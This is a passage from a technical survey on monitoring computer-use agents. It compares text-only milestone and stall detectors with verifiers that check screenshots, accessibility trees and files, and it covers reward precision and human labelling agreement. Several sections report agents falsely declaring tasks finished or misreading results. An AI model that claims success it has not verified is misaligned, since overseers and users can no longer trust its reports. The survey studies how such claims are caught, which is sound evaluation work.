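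The Stuck Monitor's F1 is much higher partly because stalls are common. The Milestone Monitor fires on about 3.6% of non-milestone steps, while the Stuck Monitor fires on about 5% of non-stall steps. If milestones made up 36% of steps and the Milestone Monitor's recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, its precision would be about 91%, the same as the Stuck Monitor's. The difference in recall (64.9% against 92.0%) doesn't depend on the base rate in this way, so milestones seem to be harder to recognise.

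The two milestone rows imply different base rates, about 7% and 12%, although Wei and colleagues describe them as covering the same data. The dropped steps could be one reason, since a single GPT-5.2 pass marks some steps that the other passes do not, and its share of positives could therefore be higher than in the filtered data. But this does not easily explain why the stall rates differ in the opposite direction, at 36% for the detector and 24% for GPT-5.2. The rows may not cover the same steps, in which case the gap between F1 scores of 62.0% and 77.1% is only a rough guide to how far the small model falls short of the large one.

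In OSWorld-Pro, human annotators judged that 10.6% of steps completed a subgoal, an independent figure that falls between the two estimates. Their definition differed because they worked from a fixed list and had no rule about spacing. At a base rate of 10.6%, the Milestone Monitor's precision would be about 68%, again assuming the same recall and false-alarm rate.

### Weak points in the evidence

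The most serious problem is that GPT-5.2 labelled the runs from text alone, and no person or program checked the screen. The test therefore measures whether the detector agrees with GPT-5.2's labels, which are based on what the agent wrote. If the agent wrote that it had exported a PDF when it had not, GPT-5.2 and the detector could both mark the step as a milestone, and the test would count this as a correct detection.

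GPT-5.2 also had information that the detector lacks. In their main description, Wei and colleagues say it judged one window at a time, but the labelling prompt they print includes the whole run. When two plausible milestones are only a step or two apart, GPT-5.2 has to choose between them because of the spacing rule, and it can see the later steps when it does. The detector has to decide at the first one, before it sees the second, so some of its apparent errors may be reasonable given the steps it had seen.

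The test is also easier than real use because it leaves out the ambiguous steps, which a detector in a live run would have to score. Wei and colleagues do not report how many steps they excluded, but even a few could lower the detector's precision. Suppose they dropped 5 steps for every 100 they kept, and the detector would fire on half of the dropped steps. It would then raise about 10.6 alarms instead of 8.1. Only 4.8 of the 10.6 would match a majority label, so precision would fall from 59% to 45%.

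They do not say whether the 80/20 split kept each run's steps together. If they split individual steps at random, about 96% of test steps would have a direct neighbour in the training set, and neighbouring windows share five of their six steps. Such overlap can make test scores misleadingly high. In *LEASH*, Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026) ran a preliminary check for a different kind of monitor, splitting the data without regard to tasks. The result was 0.997, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, which they attributed to overlap between steps of the same run. When no task appeared in both the training and test sets, their monitor for individual steps scored about 0.6.

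A leak like this would probably inflate the Stuck Monitor's score more than the Milestone Monitor's. Neighbouring steps in a stall usually have the same label, so memorising one helps predict the next. The labeller kept milestones at least three steps apart, so the steps next to a milestone are normally negative, and memorising them could even hurt performance. Wei and colleagues have released their detectors and trajectories, so someone should be able to repeat the test with whole runs held out.

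The 62.0% also has two smaller problems. Wei and colleagues chose the model version with the best F1 on the test data rather than on a separate validation set, so the result is somewhat optimistic. The test set is also small. If the training runs were about as long as EvoCUA-8B's runs on OSWorld (30.9 steps), the test set would contain about 1,850 steps and 140 milestones. The margin of error on recall would then be about eight percentage points either way, and probably more, because steps from the same run are not independent.

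All the accuracy figures come from EvoCUA-8B. Wei and colleagues used their system with three other small agents but did not report the detectors' accuracy on any of them. A classifier that has learned one agent's phrasing may be less accurate on an agent that writes tersely or reports success more readily.

### The agent's text is a record of its beliefs

The main weakness of the input is that the agent's text describes what the agent believes happened, which can differ from what did happen. Even perfect labels would not fix this. The agent looks at a screenshot before it writes, so its account is usually informative, but it can misread the screen or assume that an action worked.

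Timing makes this worse, because the reasoning at each step only describes the action the agent is about to take. In the slide-alignment run, the text at the labelled milestone would be the same even if the click on "Right" missed. Waiting for the next step's reasoning would give the detector a description of the result after a short delay.

Studies of failed runs suggest that agents' mistaken beliefs are common. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) describes agents that complete a plausible series of clicks and declare success without checking that the exported file exists or that the program saved the change. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) uses the term "belief failure" for a run that the agent ends as finished although a required change is missing. Agents that worked from text usually failed by stopping too early like this, while those limited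 to the graphical interface often never declared the task done. A text-based detector may therefore encounter fewer false endings with graphical-interface agents, but these agents can still be wrong about intermediate results.

Taking a screenshot can change the screen. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) describes an agent whose screenshot tool closed a dropdown menu before the agent could choose an option. The agent kept reopening the menu and closing it with another screenshot, indefinitely. In the same study, another agent kept typing into a field that had stopped responding. The Stuck Monitor might catch both failures because the actions repeat. But if an entry failed once and the agent moved on as if it had worked, the text would show no such repetition.

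The agent's words are still a useful starting point for detecting milestones. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), human reviewers used the agent's notes to identify what it was attempting and find possible evidence of progress, but counted a subgoal only if the recorded change in the environment supported it. The Milestone Monitor is best used in the same way, as a lightweight method for choosing which steps to check properly.

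### Other inputs and other windows

Researchers have tried several alternatives to a six-step window of text, though most of them answer a slightly different question.

One way to avoid counting a milestone twice is to tell the detector which milestone to look for. *AndroidLens* (2025), a phone benchmark that predates the Milestone Monitor, divides a finished run into segments of ten actions by default. For milestones with a fixed order, it gives GPT-4o one segment with its screenshots and one milestone, and asks whether the agent has completed that milestone. If so, GPT-4o returns the step number, and the search for the next milestone begins at the following step. If not, the search for the same milestone continues in a new segment that starts from the last step of the old one. This method needs a list of milestones written in advance and a large model to read every segment. *Adaptive Milestone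 Reward for GUI Agents* (2026), a training method, gets its list from a successful run.

A detector can also keep a record that outlasts any window. Chen, Li and Qin (2026), in *From Interaction to Capability*, turn the instruction into a set of requirements before the run, each with a rule for what counts as evidence. Their system reports progress when a requirement q changes from unresolved to established and the new observation ξ satisfies its rule:

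Adv(q) = 1 if q changes from unresolved to established and V_q(ξ) = 1; otherwise 0

The system does not count the same achievement twice, however long ago it happened, because an established requirement must be reopened before it can be established again.

Their evidence rules also address the risk that an agent believes a step has succeeded when it hasn't. When the agent fills in a form, the system treats the typed text as a draft and a click on Save as an attempt to save it. It counts the result as saved only after an appropriate confirmation appears on the screen. These three stages are easy to confuse in a window of text, because an agent may write "I have saved the event" after any of them. The rules only partly prevent this error, because a model still has to interpret the screen, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous cues can mislead it.

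The record was tested mainly as a memory for the agent, and it raised the success rate on 117 phone tasks from 12.0% to 28.2%. This is good evidence that tracking verified progress is useful, but it doesn't provide a precision or recall to compare with the Milestone Monitor's.

The widest window is the entire run, which Wang and colleagues eventually used to judge runs in OSWorld-Pro. They first asked a model about every subgoal at every step, which means about 500 calls for the first question alone in a run of 55 steps and nine subgoals. They then gave the model a record of which subgoals the agent had already targeted, which reduced the number of calls but forced the model to process the steps in order. Their final design puts every step's reasoning, action and screenshot in one request.

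The best judge scored a macro-F1 of 94.3% on subgoal completion. Macro-F1 here is the average of the F1 for steps that complete a subgoal and the F1 for steps that do not, and the Milestone Monitor would score about 79% on it. The comparison is still rough because the tasks and labels differ, and Wang and colleagues scored completion only where the judge had answered the preceding questions correctly. Their judge also works after the run has ended, using a large model and an average of about 145,000 input tokens per task, so it can't replace a detector that has to run at every step.

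*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses everything up to the current step, so it can be used during a live run. It predicts whether the run is heading for failure, which makes it closer to the Stuck Monitor than to a milestone detector. It combines 31 simple measures of behaviour, such as repeated actions and error messages, with 18 measures of how consistent the agent's answers are when it is asked the same question several times. The error messages are valuable because they come from the browser rather than from the agent's account of events. Across five agents and two benchmarks, the combined monitor ranked a failing point in a run above a sound one between 65% and 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Pan and colleagues kept all the runs of a task on the same side of each training and test split, so the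 possible leak described above does not affect these figures.

It is also possible to bypass the agent's words and read its internal activity. This is the approach in *LEASH*, which uses a single step with no window. Wang, Oh and colleagues record the numbers in the model's last layer as it finishes writing an action, and compare them with the same numbers from earlier runs. The score for a step is

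u = d²(successes) − d²(failures)

where each d is the distance to the average of past steps with that outcome. A high score means that the step looks more like past failures. The computation is nearly free, because the model has already produced these numbers, but it requires access to the model's internals, which companies do not usually give to customers.

For individual steps, the score based on the agents' internal activity separated failing from successful subgoals only slightly better than chance, at 0.609 for one agent and 0.575 for another, where 0.5 is guessing. Wang, Oh and colleagues call its effectiveness moderate.

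## Confirming milestones from screenshots and system state

The text-only detector by Wei and colleagues often mistakes an agent's words for progress, so a second model or program, the milestone verifier, has to check the steps the detector flags. The verifier can be slow because it runs only on those few steps.

Suppose the agent in the sales task announces that it has exported the presentation as a PDF. A verifier could compare the screenshots from before and after the last click. They would show that the export window closed, but it would also have closed if the agent had pressed Cancel. The current screenshot alone is even less useful, since the presentation looks the same whether or not a PDF exists. A longer sequence of screenshots might show the agent choosing the PDF format, typing a file name and pressing Export without an error message, which makes success likely. The verifier can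 settle the question by checking the disk for the PDF.

For other milestones, a screenshot is better evidence. For example, it clearly shows when a caption covers part of a chart, which is hard to work out from the file.

### Comparing two screenshots

Wei and colleagues' detector raises an alarm without describing the milestone, so their verifier first infers the intended milestone and then compares two screenshots to decide whether the agent achieved it. In the slide-alignment run, for example, it might infer that the milestone was to move the first textbox to the right, and then check whether the textbox has moved. A single screenshot couldn't show whether the agent moved the textbox or it was already there.

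The inference is the weaker part of this procedure because the verifier can infer a condition that is too easy to meet. Suppose an agent inserts a table of GPT-4's results in the wrong section of the report. It has met the condition "the report contains a new table" but not "the 'Main Results' section contains a new table", so the verdict depends on which condition the verifier infers.

OS-Themis, the grading system by Li and colleagues, uses one model to write the question and another, the Verifier, to answer it from the screenshots before and after a single step. The question must be about something visible, such as whether an expense named "Lunch" no longer appears in a list. The Verifier also receives the task, the action and the agent's reasoning, but it may use the reasoning only to understand what the agent was trying to do. It answers success, failure or uncertain, and lists the visible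 details behind its answer. When Li and colleagues removed the written question, the Verifier became too lenient, and the system's precision on whole runs fell from 92.8% to 84.6%.

This comparison can fail because of timing. If a page takes ten seconds to load, the second screenshot may show only a spinning wheel. The last step of a run has no second screenshot, so Li and colleagues tell the model that writes the questions to avoid that step.

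### Choosing which frames to look at

The DYNAREV benchmark needs a decision after every step of a live run, because it changes the user's request as soon as the agent reaches a milestone. Zhang and colleagues define a trigger

φ(M_k, s_t) = 1 if the agent has reached milestone M_k in the current state s_t; otherwise 0

and deliver the next change before the agent's next step whenever the trigger equals 1. A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, makes the decision from the current page alone. The cost of each check therefore doesn't grow with the run.

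This works because Zhang and colleagues word each milestone so that the page shows whether it has been reached. It would work badly for "the agent has sent the email", since the confirmation may vanish after a few seconds. The agent is also penalised for an undetected milestone, because the benchmark never delivers the change that should have followed and counts that change's requirements as unsatisfied.

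Old evidence can also mislead a judge. *GUI-CC* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests world models, which imitate an app by generating the screen that should follow each action. An agent attempts 200 phone tasks inside these imitations. Each task has an ordered list of milestones, some of which require a state to survive a change of screen. The judge ignores evidence from before the earliest frame allowed for a milestone. For example, a milestone might require an article to still be saved after the agent leaves the app and returns. A frame from before the agent left can't confirm this, even if it shows the article as saved.

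The score is the share of milestones reached in unbroken order from the start. With five milestones, a run that misses the second scores 20% whatever happens afterwards. The order rule doesn't help the judge detect errors, though. Fu and colleagues checked by hand and found many generated runs that had high consistency scores even though the wrong item was selected or an old search query remained. They warn that judges may overlook such errors when the layout looks reasonable.

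In a long run, the screenshot that shows whether the agent succeeded may come well before the end. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone task in which the agent had to choose a park. Its answer read well, and two of the three other judges passed the run, but a map 18 steps before the end showed a closer park than the one it chose. In a shopping task, the final screen showed cheap shoes, but the accessibility tree showed that the page was a keyword search, not the category page, and that it also listed shoes above the price limit.

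VeriCUA can search a recording for such frames, enlarge part of one, or read the accessibility tree if the recording includes it. With screenshots alone, it reached a decision on 33% of recorded WebArena runs without falling back on a quick first impression. Adding the tree raised this share to 75% and left overall accuracy unchanged at 80.0%. With the tree alone, the share was 85%, but accuracy fell to 76.7%.

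Giving a judge every frame at once is not a good solution either. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, divide a finished run into subtasks before judging it:

1. A model reads the actions as text, without screenshots, and marks where each subtask begins and ends.
2. A vision-language model examines one subtask at a time with its screenshots. It returns success, partial success or failure, explains any error and suggests a correction.
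3. A third model call combines these reports into a verdict on the whole run.

GUIDE matched human success-or-failure labels on 95.8% of 932 runs from an e-commerce company. WebJudge, an existing method that selects key frames and judges them together, matched 90.5%. On runs of 50 to 80 steps, GUIDE scored 93.2% and WebJudge 75.0%. The published percentages fit a group of only 44 runs, so this gap is about eight runs. Because 82% of the runs in that group were failures, a judge that labelled every run a failure would also have beaten WebJudge.

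Most of GUIDE's 39 mistakes came from missing knowledge of the business, such as what state a product listing should end in, and more frames would not have helped with those.

### Many small successes and one decisive failure

A run can contain twenty correct clicks and one missing save. A judge that sees all of them together may let the twenty outweigh the one, a problem that Li and colleagues call evidence dilution. OS-Themis uses four models to counter it:

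1. The Selector proposes milestones to check, working from the task and a text record of the run that includes the agent's reasoning and actions.
2. The Verifier checks those steps from the screenshots. The Selector reads its answers and may request further steps, for up to six rounds.
3. The Reviewer searches the same record for missing requirements and for actions that could undo earlier work, such as a repeated click. For each problem it names the evidence that would confirm or refute it, and the Selector and Verifier investigate. This can happen twice.
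4. The Judge reads the task, the record and all the findings, and passes or fails the whole run.

In one example, the agent has to add "Hello, World!" to the top of a note in the Android app Markor. It opens the note, puts the cursor at the top, types "Hello, world!" and stops without saving. The Verifier passed all four milestones and wrongly described the capitalisation as correct, so a verdict at that point would have passed the run. The Reviewer then flagged the lower-case "w" and the missing save, and after a second check the Judge failed the run.

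Li and colleagues tested OS-Themis on 1,409 runs from five benchmarks covering Ubuntu, Android, Windows, macOS and the web. Each benchmark's own script provided the correct labels, which were 700 successes and 709 failures. They compared OS-Themis with two earlier methods, running each method with the same eight models. DigiRL's method checks the screens in order and marks the run as a success as soon as one seems to satisfy the task. ZeroGUI's method checks only the last two screens.

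OS-Themis averaged 81.6% accuracy, 18.8 points above DigiRL's method and 7.7 above ZeroGUI's. With DigiRL's method, every screen gives the judge another chance to pass a failed run. If a judge wrongly accepted 3% of screens, independently of one another, it would accept 46% of failed runs with 20 screens (1 − 0.97²⁰). The lead over ZeroGUI's method is partly due to GPT-5-mini, which rejected nearly every run under ZeroGUI's method and gained 20 points from OS-Themis. The other seven models gained 6.0 points on average.

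They also tested the system with parts removed one at a time, using Qwen3-VL-235B, the most accurate of the eight models. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures and the numbers of successes and failures.

| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Failed runs accepted | Recall minus failed runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.0% | 92.8% | 82.3% | 6.3% | 76.0 points |
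| No Reviewer | 86.9% | 85.7% | 88.4% | 14.6% | 73.8 points |
| No Selector (check every step) | 83.3% | 79.7% | 88.9% | 22.4% | 66.5 points |
| No Verifier (assume milestones achieved) | 81.9% | 77.2% | 90.1% | 26.3% | 63.8 points |
| No Judge (any failed milestone fails the run) | 52.5% | 89.7% | 5.0% | 0.6% | 4.4 points |

Checking every step made the system more lenient, as evidence dilution predicts. Strictness alone doesn't solve the problem. The version without a Judge rejected 95% of successful runs, because the Verifier failed to confirm at least one milestone in nearly all of them. The Selector chose about seven milestones per run, so if they were independent, each would have passed only about 65% of the time in a successful run (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05).

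That is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' definition of a milestone as a necessary state. Either the Verifier rejects many real achievements, or the Selector often picks steps that a successful run can get wrong and recover from. Li and colleagues favour the second explanation. The Selector also marks 36% of all steps, several times the share implied by Wei and colleagues' labels, so it probably picks many ordinary steps.

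Zhai and colleagues found the same effect in a milder form. When they counted every run with an unsuccessful subtask as a failure, GUIDE's recall fell from 93.6% to 69.3%. Their runs averaged only about 3.5 subtasks, which leaves fewer chances for a harmless error to make a good run count as a failure.

### Why precision matters more for training

The Reviewer raises precision and lowers recall, and Li and colleagues accept this because they use the verdicts as rewards. Their argument has a simple mathematical form. Let p be the agent's true success rate, ρ the verifier's recall and α the share of failed runs it accepts. The average reward is

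pρ + (1 − p)α = α + (ρ − α)p

so each increase in the true success rate raises the average reward by ρ − α times as much. A perfect verifier has ρ − α = 1. If α equals ρ, the reward is the same on average for good and bad runs, and the agent learns nothing.

In this formula a point of recall is worth exactly as much as a point of α. The Reviewer is worthwhile because it lowers α by 8.3 points and recall by only 6.1, which raises ρ − α from 73.8 to 76.0 points. This is a small gain, but the effect on precision is larger when the agent is weak:

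precision = pρ / (pρ + (1 − p)α)

For an agent that succeeds on 10% of its attempts, the Reviewer would raise precision from about 40% to 59%, so two in five rewarded runs would still be failures. The 59% is much lower than the Reviewer's 92.8% precision on a test set where half the runs succeed.

Li and colleagues then trained two small agents on 96 tasks, with four attempts each, using the verdicts as an outcome reward. On AndroidWorld, Qwen3-VL-4B improved from 45.3% to 51.3% and Qwen3-VL-8B from 47.6% to 54.7%. Training with ZeroGUI's method gave 46.1% and 51.7%, respectively. In a larger run with 1,024 tasks, the 4B agent reached 55.6%, a gain of 10.3 points. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks, so the 8B agent's three-point lead over ZeroGUI's method amounts to three or four tasks, and Li and colleagues report only one training run for each combination of agent and method. The gains over the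 untrained agents are more convincing.

The verdicts were also useful for selecting training examples. Training on only the runs that OS-Themis accepted from a collection of 15,110 improved the two agents by 6.9 and 5.0 points, while training on the whole collection made them worse.

Sun and colleagues, another group, got less favourable results when they retested a cut-down OS-Themis, with two model calls and at most four milestones, on 1,019 runs labelled by people. It judged 80.2% of the runs correctly, compared with 82.2% for a judge that makes a single call. On the 284 hardest runs, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the single-call judge. This was not a test of the full system, but the results suggest that checking milestones helps most when a run is difficult to judge.

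### What the screen does not show

*StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a computer-use agent whose verifier can inspect the machine during the run. The agent keeps a list of milestones, each marked as pending, verified or reverted, and only the verifier can change these marks. If the agent claims to have finished a milestone, it stays pending until the verifier has evidence.

The check takes place when the part of the system that clicks and types returns control to the part that plans. The verifier receives the current screenshot, up to four earlier ones, text from the accessibility tree and the last eight replies from the acting model. It then proceeds as follows:

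1. It reads the user's task and treats that text as the authority, even where the milestone's label differs.
2. It judges from the visible evidence whether the agent has met every condition.
3. If success depends on something a screenshot can't prove, it may request one read-only check.
4. A definite result from the check overrides the visual judgement. If the check is inconclusive, the visual judgement stands.

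The first rule protects against badly written milestones, such as "The report contains a table" in the report task, which is too lenient. The available checks are a text search in a file, the browser's address, an element in the accessibility tree, the contents of a spreadsheet, document or presentation, and a small set of permitted commands. The checks have to be read-only because one that changes the machine could create or destroy the state it was meant to confirm.

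In one run, the agent had to extract an image from a document attachment and set it as the wallpaper. On screen, the export seemed to have worked, but the verifier found no matching file and kept the milestone pending. The agent tried another method, and the verifier accepted the milestone once the image was on the disk.

Wu and colleagues compared their verifier with one limited to screenshots on 354 finished runs, using the benchmark's script as the correct answer. Recall rose from 67% to 81% and F1 from 70% to 76%, which implies a precision of about 73% for the screenshot verifier and 72% for theirs. Access to files therefore helped mainly by confirming real successes that the screen left in doubt. More than a quarter of the runs their verifier accepted were still failures.

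In a review of 100 disagreements over intermediate milestones, the verifier with machine access was right in 63 cases and the screenshot verifier in 31, while six were unclear. The screenshot verifier tended to be right when a machine check read out-of-date information or matched something that only resembled the goal. When the two verifiers conflict, running another check would be safer than automatically accepting the machine check's result.

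VeriCUA has stricter rules for combining evidence. After the run ends, it explores the machine to learn which apps, folders and databases exist, then turns the instruction into a list of requirements and chooses checks for each. One reading of a file, database or stored setting can confirm a requirement, but rejecting a requirement takes two separate readings that contradict it. If the evidence is insufficient to confirm or reject a requirement, the system abstains.

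Checking some requirements also takes a record of the system's state from before the run. In one task, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three. Both of the other verifiers passed the run, but VeriCUA found the three clips in the phone's media store. A record of the storage from before the run lets it count only the new files.

Sun and colleagues compared it with a model that sees only the final screenshot and with a checking script that a model writes for each task. ScienceBoard, the third benchmark below, consists of tasks in scientific software. Abstentions count as failures in the accuracy columns.

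| Benchmark | Final screenshot | Generated script | VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 78.4% | 82.4% | 90.5% | 82% | 95.1% |
| OSWorld | 73.4% | 75.9% | 79.5% | 78% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard | 71.6% | 76.9% | 86.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

The agent succeeded on only 23.7% of the ScienceBoard tasks, so a verifier that failed every run would have scored 76.3%, about as much as the generated script. Sun and colleagues say the script did poorly there because it looked in the wrong places, since the model wrote it without first exploring the machine. VeriCUA's OSWorld figure may be too low because, by their count, about 18 of the 28 runs it was marked wrong for accepting were successes that the official script had failed.

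A comparison on AndroidWorld shows most clearly how machine access helps. Using only the graphical interface, VeriCUA reached a verdict on 45% of runs and recognised 58% of the successes. When it could also check files and databases, these figures rose to 82% and 88%. It wrongly accepted three of the 41 failed runs in each setting. As in Wu and colleagues' test, the hidden state mostly helped to recognise successes that would otherwise have been missed.

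VeriCUA's longer investigation is harder to justify when only a recording of the run is available. With the same model, a single-call judge was right on 87.0% of the 1,019 labelled runs and VeriCUA on 87.2%. On the hard subset, the single-call judge scored 57.0% and VeriCUA 70.4%. It would be sensible to make the single call first and investigate further only in doubtful cases, provided there is a way to identify them.

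### Keeping the agent's claims out of the evidence

A verifier that reads the agent's account may repeat it. Sun and colleagues guard against this by labelling every piece of evidence as attested or asserted. A file reading or a screenshot taken after the action is attested. The agent's closing message is asserted, and so is a screenshot taken before the action, because it can show what the agent intended but not what resulted. Asserted evidence can suggest where to look but cannot confirm a requirement by itself. The program that runs the checks assigns the labels, so the verifying model can't change asserted evidence to attested. VeriCUA rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of success across the three benchmarks.

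In Wu and colleagues' StructAgent, a separate auditor tries to refute the agent's claim that it has finished the whole task. The auditor receives the task, the screenshots, the accessibility tree and the evidence already accepted, but none of the planner's reasoning. In a task that required 21 cities in a spreadsheet, the auditor rejected a claim of completion when only eight were there, and the agent then filled in the rest.

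OS-Themis is more exposed to this error than its Verifier's instructions suggest. Judging by the prompts that Li and colleagues print, only the Verifier receives images, while the Selector, Reviewer and Judge work from text, much of it written by the agent. On AgentRewardBench, a collection of web runs, OS-Themis's recall was at most 54%, compared with 74% to 90% for judges that made a single call.

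Li and colleagues give two reasons for the low recall: the collection contains far more failures than successes, and many of the successful runs record actions without any reasoning. The first can't explain low recall, which depends only on the successful runs. The second is plausible, and it means the system may mark a successful run as a failure because the agent didn't record its reasoning.

### Cost and coverage

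OS-Themis averages 14 model calls, about 165,000 input tokens and two minutes per run. VeriCUA's live checks take about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds, but its investigations of recordings use 150,000 to 378,000 tokens. All of these procedures would be too expensive to run at every step of a live agent. Verifying a single flagged milestone can be much cheaper if the verifier starts with the evidence most likely to show whether the agent reached it.

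| Evidence | Cost | What it can settle | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots before and after a step | One model call with two images | Whether an action visibly changed the screen | Slow effects, unsaved work, later undoing |
| Current page alone | One short call, cheap enough for every step | Whether a visible state holds now | How the state arose, and anything no longer on the page |
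| Sequence of frames | Grows with the length of the run | Order, persistence, a decisive moment many steps back | Hidden state, and small errors on plausible screens |
| Accessibility tree | Usually less than images, if the program provides one | Exact labels and values, which page is open | Layout and appearance |
| Files, databases and settings | Access to the machine and knowledge of where each app stores its data | Saved content, exact numbers of new items | Appearance, effects the app does not store, out-of-date copies |
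| The agent's own text | Almost nothing | What the agent was trying to do | Whether it worked |

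## Testing a detector against human labels

Researchers need runs in which people have marked the true milestones to measure how often a detector or verifier is right. OSWorld-Pro, which Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA released in September 2026, is a good example of how to collect these labels. It covers 305 tasks and 2,814 subgoals, with one labelled run per task. People answered four questions about each of roughly 16,800 steps, producing 67,264 labels.

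### Labelling a run step by step

An annotator first drops any task whose goal is unclear and corrects the list of subgoals. The annotator then answers these questions for every step, in this order:

1. Target: which subgoal is the agent working towards, if any?
2. Feasibility: could the agent complete that subgoal in this environment if it acted well?
3. Progress: did the step observably advance the subgoal?
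4. Completion: did the step fully achieve the subgoal for the first time?

If a step has no target subgoal, the answers for feasibility, progress and completion are all "no". If the subgoal is infeasible, the step can't count as progress or completion. A click that misses its button gets a "no" for progress, because an attempt alone isn't enough. Annotators judged the targeted subgoal feasible on 84.7% of steps and saw progress on 59.8%, but only 10.6% of steps completed a subgoal.

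The guidelines also cover the steps around a completion. Suppose the agent in the sales task pastes the chart into slide 4, closes a leftover dialog and then zooms in to check the result. The paste completes the subgoal. Closing the dialog is clean-up, which still belongs to that subgoal but doesn't complete it again. Zooming in only confirms what the agent has already done, so it usually counts as neither progress nor completion. A detector that waits for the agent to check its work will therefore mark the completion later than the human labels do.

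If the agent restarts a step, for example by deleting the chart and pasting it again by another method, only the second paste counts as a completion. This makes sense for grading a finished run, but it penalises a live detector, which works during the run, for reporting the first paste. The chart was on the slide at that point, and the deletion hadn't happened yet. To test a live detector, it would be better to label both pastes as completions and the deletion as a reversal.

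Labelling a task took between 5 and 20 hours, and the whole project took more than 5,000. A reviewer labelled each run before seeing the annotator's answers. If the two disagreed on more than 5% of steps, the task went back for rework.

### How far people agree

Like accuracy, raw agreement is misleading when one answer is rare. Two people who each marked a random 10.6% of steps as completions would agree on 81% of steps, mostly because both would usually say "no". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

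κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of cases on which two people agree and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each of them uses each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

For example, three people judged the same 100 runs in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools. On average, each pair agreed on 89.3% of runs. Passes and failures were fairly balanced, so chance agreement was about 51% and kappa was 0.782. The same 89.3% agreement on OSWorld-Pro's completion label would give a kappa of only about 0.44.

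Wang and colleagues compared the annotators' labels with the reviewers' independent ones. The last column below is calculated from their figures, assuming that annotator and reviewer answer "yes" equally often.

| Label | Share of "yes" | Kappa | Implied raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | – | 0.987 | – |
| Feasibility | 84.7% | 0.847 | about 96% |
| Progress | 59.8% | 0.869 | about 94% |
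| Completion | 10.6% | 0.940 | about 99% |

These values are very high, but they may be slightly inflated, because the paper does not specify whether the annotators' labels date from before or after the rework. Even at these values, one person would not mark about 5% of the completions that another person marked, so a detector could be expected to reach an F1 of at most about 95% against one person's labels.

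People agree much less when the question is broader. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had at least two people judge each of 106 web runs. Kappa was 0.53 to 0.57 on whether the run succeeded, and 0.36 to 0.45 on how well the agent had carried out the task. These annotators had to decide what a reasonable user would accept, while OSWorld-Pro's annotators only had to check one narrow subgoal at a time. This difference is a good reason to label specific milestones instead of asking people for a general impression of progress.

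### Can a model replace the annotators?

Few teams can spend 5,000 hours on labelling, so Wang and colleagues tested whether language models could do it. They gave each model the whole run in one request. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, in three sizes called Sol, Terra and Luna, could handle requests this large. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers. The row for people compares the reviewers' labels with the annotators'.

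| Judge and reasoning effort | Target | Feasibility | Progress | Completion | Cost for all 305 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 97.6 | – |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, maximum | 97.0 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 94.3 | $250 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, none | 94.5 | 67.5 | 69.5 | 67.8 | $189 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra, maximum | 97.6 | 62.0 | 69.2 | 94.8 | $155 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, maximum | 97.7 | 58.9 | 52.8 | 93.3 | $15 |

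Sol is the best judge on average and comes close to people on completion, but it is much worse on progress and feasibility. Wang and colleagues suspect that these two questions are more subjective. For example, if a step adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug, either answer about progress is defensible. A subgoal that needs a certain menu option may look infeasible until someone opens the right submenu.

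Subjectivity can't explain the whole gap, because people still scored 91.6 on feasibility. Sol's 61.9 is weak, since a judge that called every subgoal feasible would score about 46. Sol also calls too many subgoals feasible. People answered "no" 15.3% of the time, while Sol did so 9.7% of the time with no reasoning and only 5.1% at maximum effort. This drop is why its feasibility score falls as effort rises.

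More reasoning greatly improves Sol's completion labels and adds fairly little to the cost, most of which is for reading the screenshots. Luna at maximum effort scores one point below Sol for about a sixteenth of the price, so it looks like the best value for someone who needs only completion labels, but it is a poor choice for labelling progress.

The completion scores overstate how well the judge detects completed subgoals because they exclude steps it got wrong at an earlier stage. Wang and colleagues score feasibility only on steps where the judge identified the right target, progress only where it was right about feasibility, and completion only where it was right about progress. Suppose an agent completes ten subgoals and the judge marks three of those steps as making no progress. Those three steps are left out of the completion score, so if the judge recognises the other seven, its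 recall on completion is 100%, although it found only seven of the ten.

A simpler measure, whether the judge correctly labels each subgoal as completed or not by the end, avoids this problem. Sol was right for 94.1% of subgoals, compared with 95.6% for people. A judge that called every subgoal completed would have been right for about 65%. However, this measure ignores timing, so a judge could credit the wrong step and still be scored as correct.

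Other evidence suggests that models are much worse at recognising mistakes than completions. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people mark 5,634 steps from 278 runs across 177 applications as correct or incorrect. The best judge they tested found 43.0% of the incorrect steps, with a precision of 48.7% (F1 45.7%). They had selected runs on which their own system was unsure, so ordinary runs would probably be easier to judge.

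Putting every screenshot in one request is also risky with weaker models. Wan and colleagues took 123 runs that could each be judged from a single screenshot and always included that screenshot. The F1 of a judge built on the small model Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 68% to 61% as they added other screenshots from the same run. Adding images of pure noise did not cause a similar drop, so the cause was the competing content rather than the length of the input. In *EVIDENT* (2026), a judge agreed with people 89% to 97% of the time when given evidence already extracted from the screenshots, and 58% to 72% when given the raw images.

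### The judge knows how the run ended

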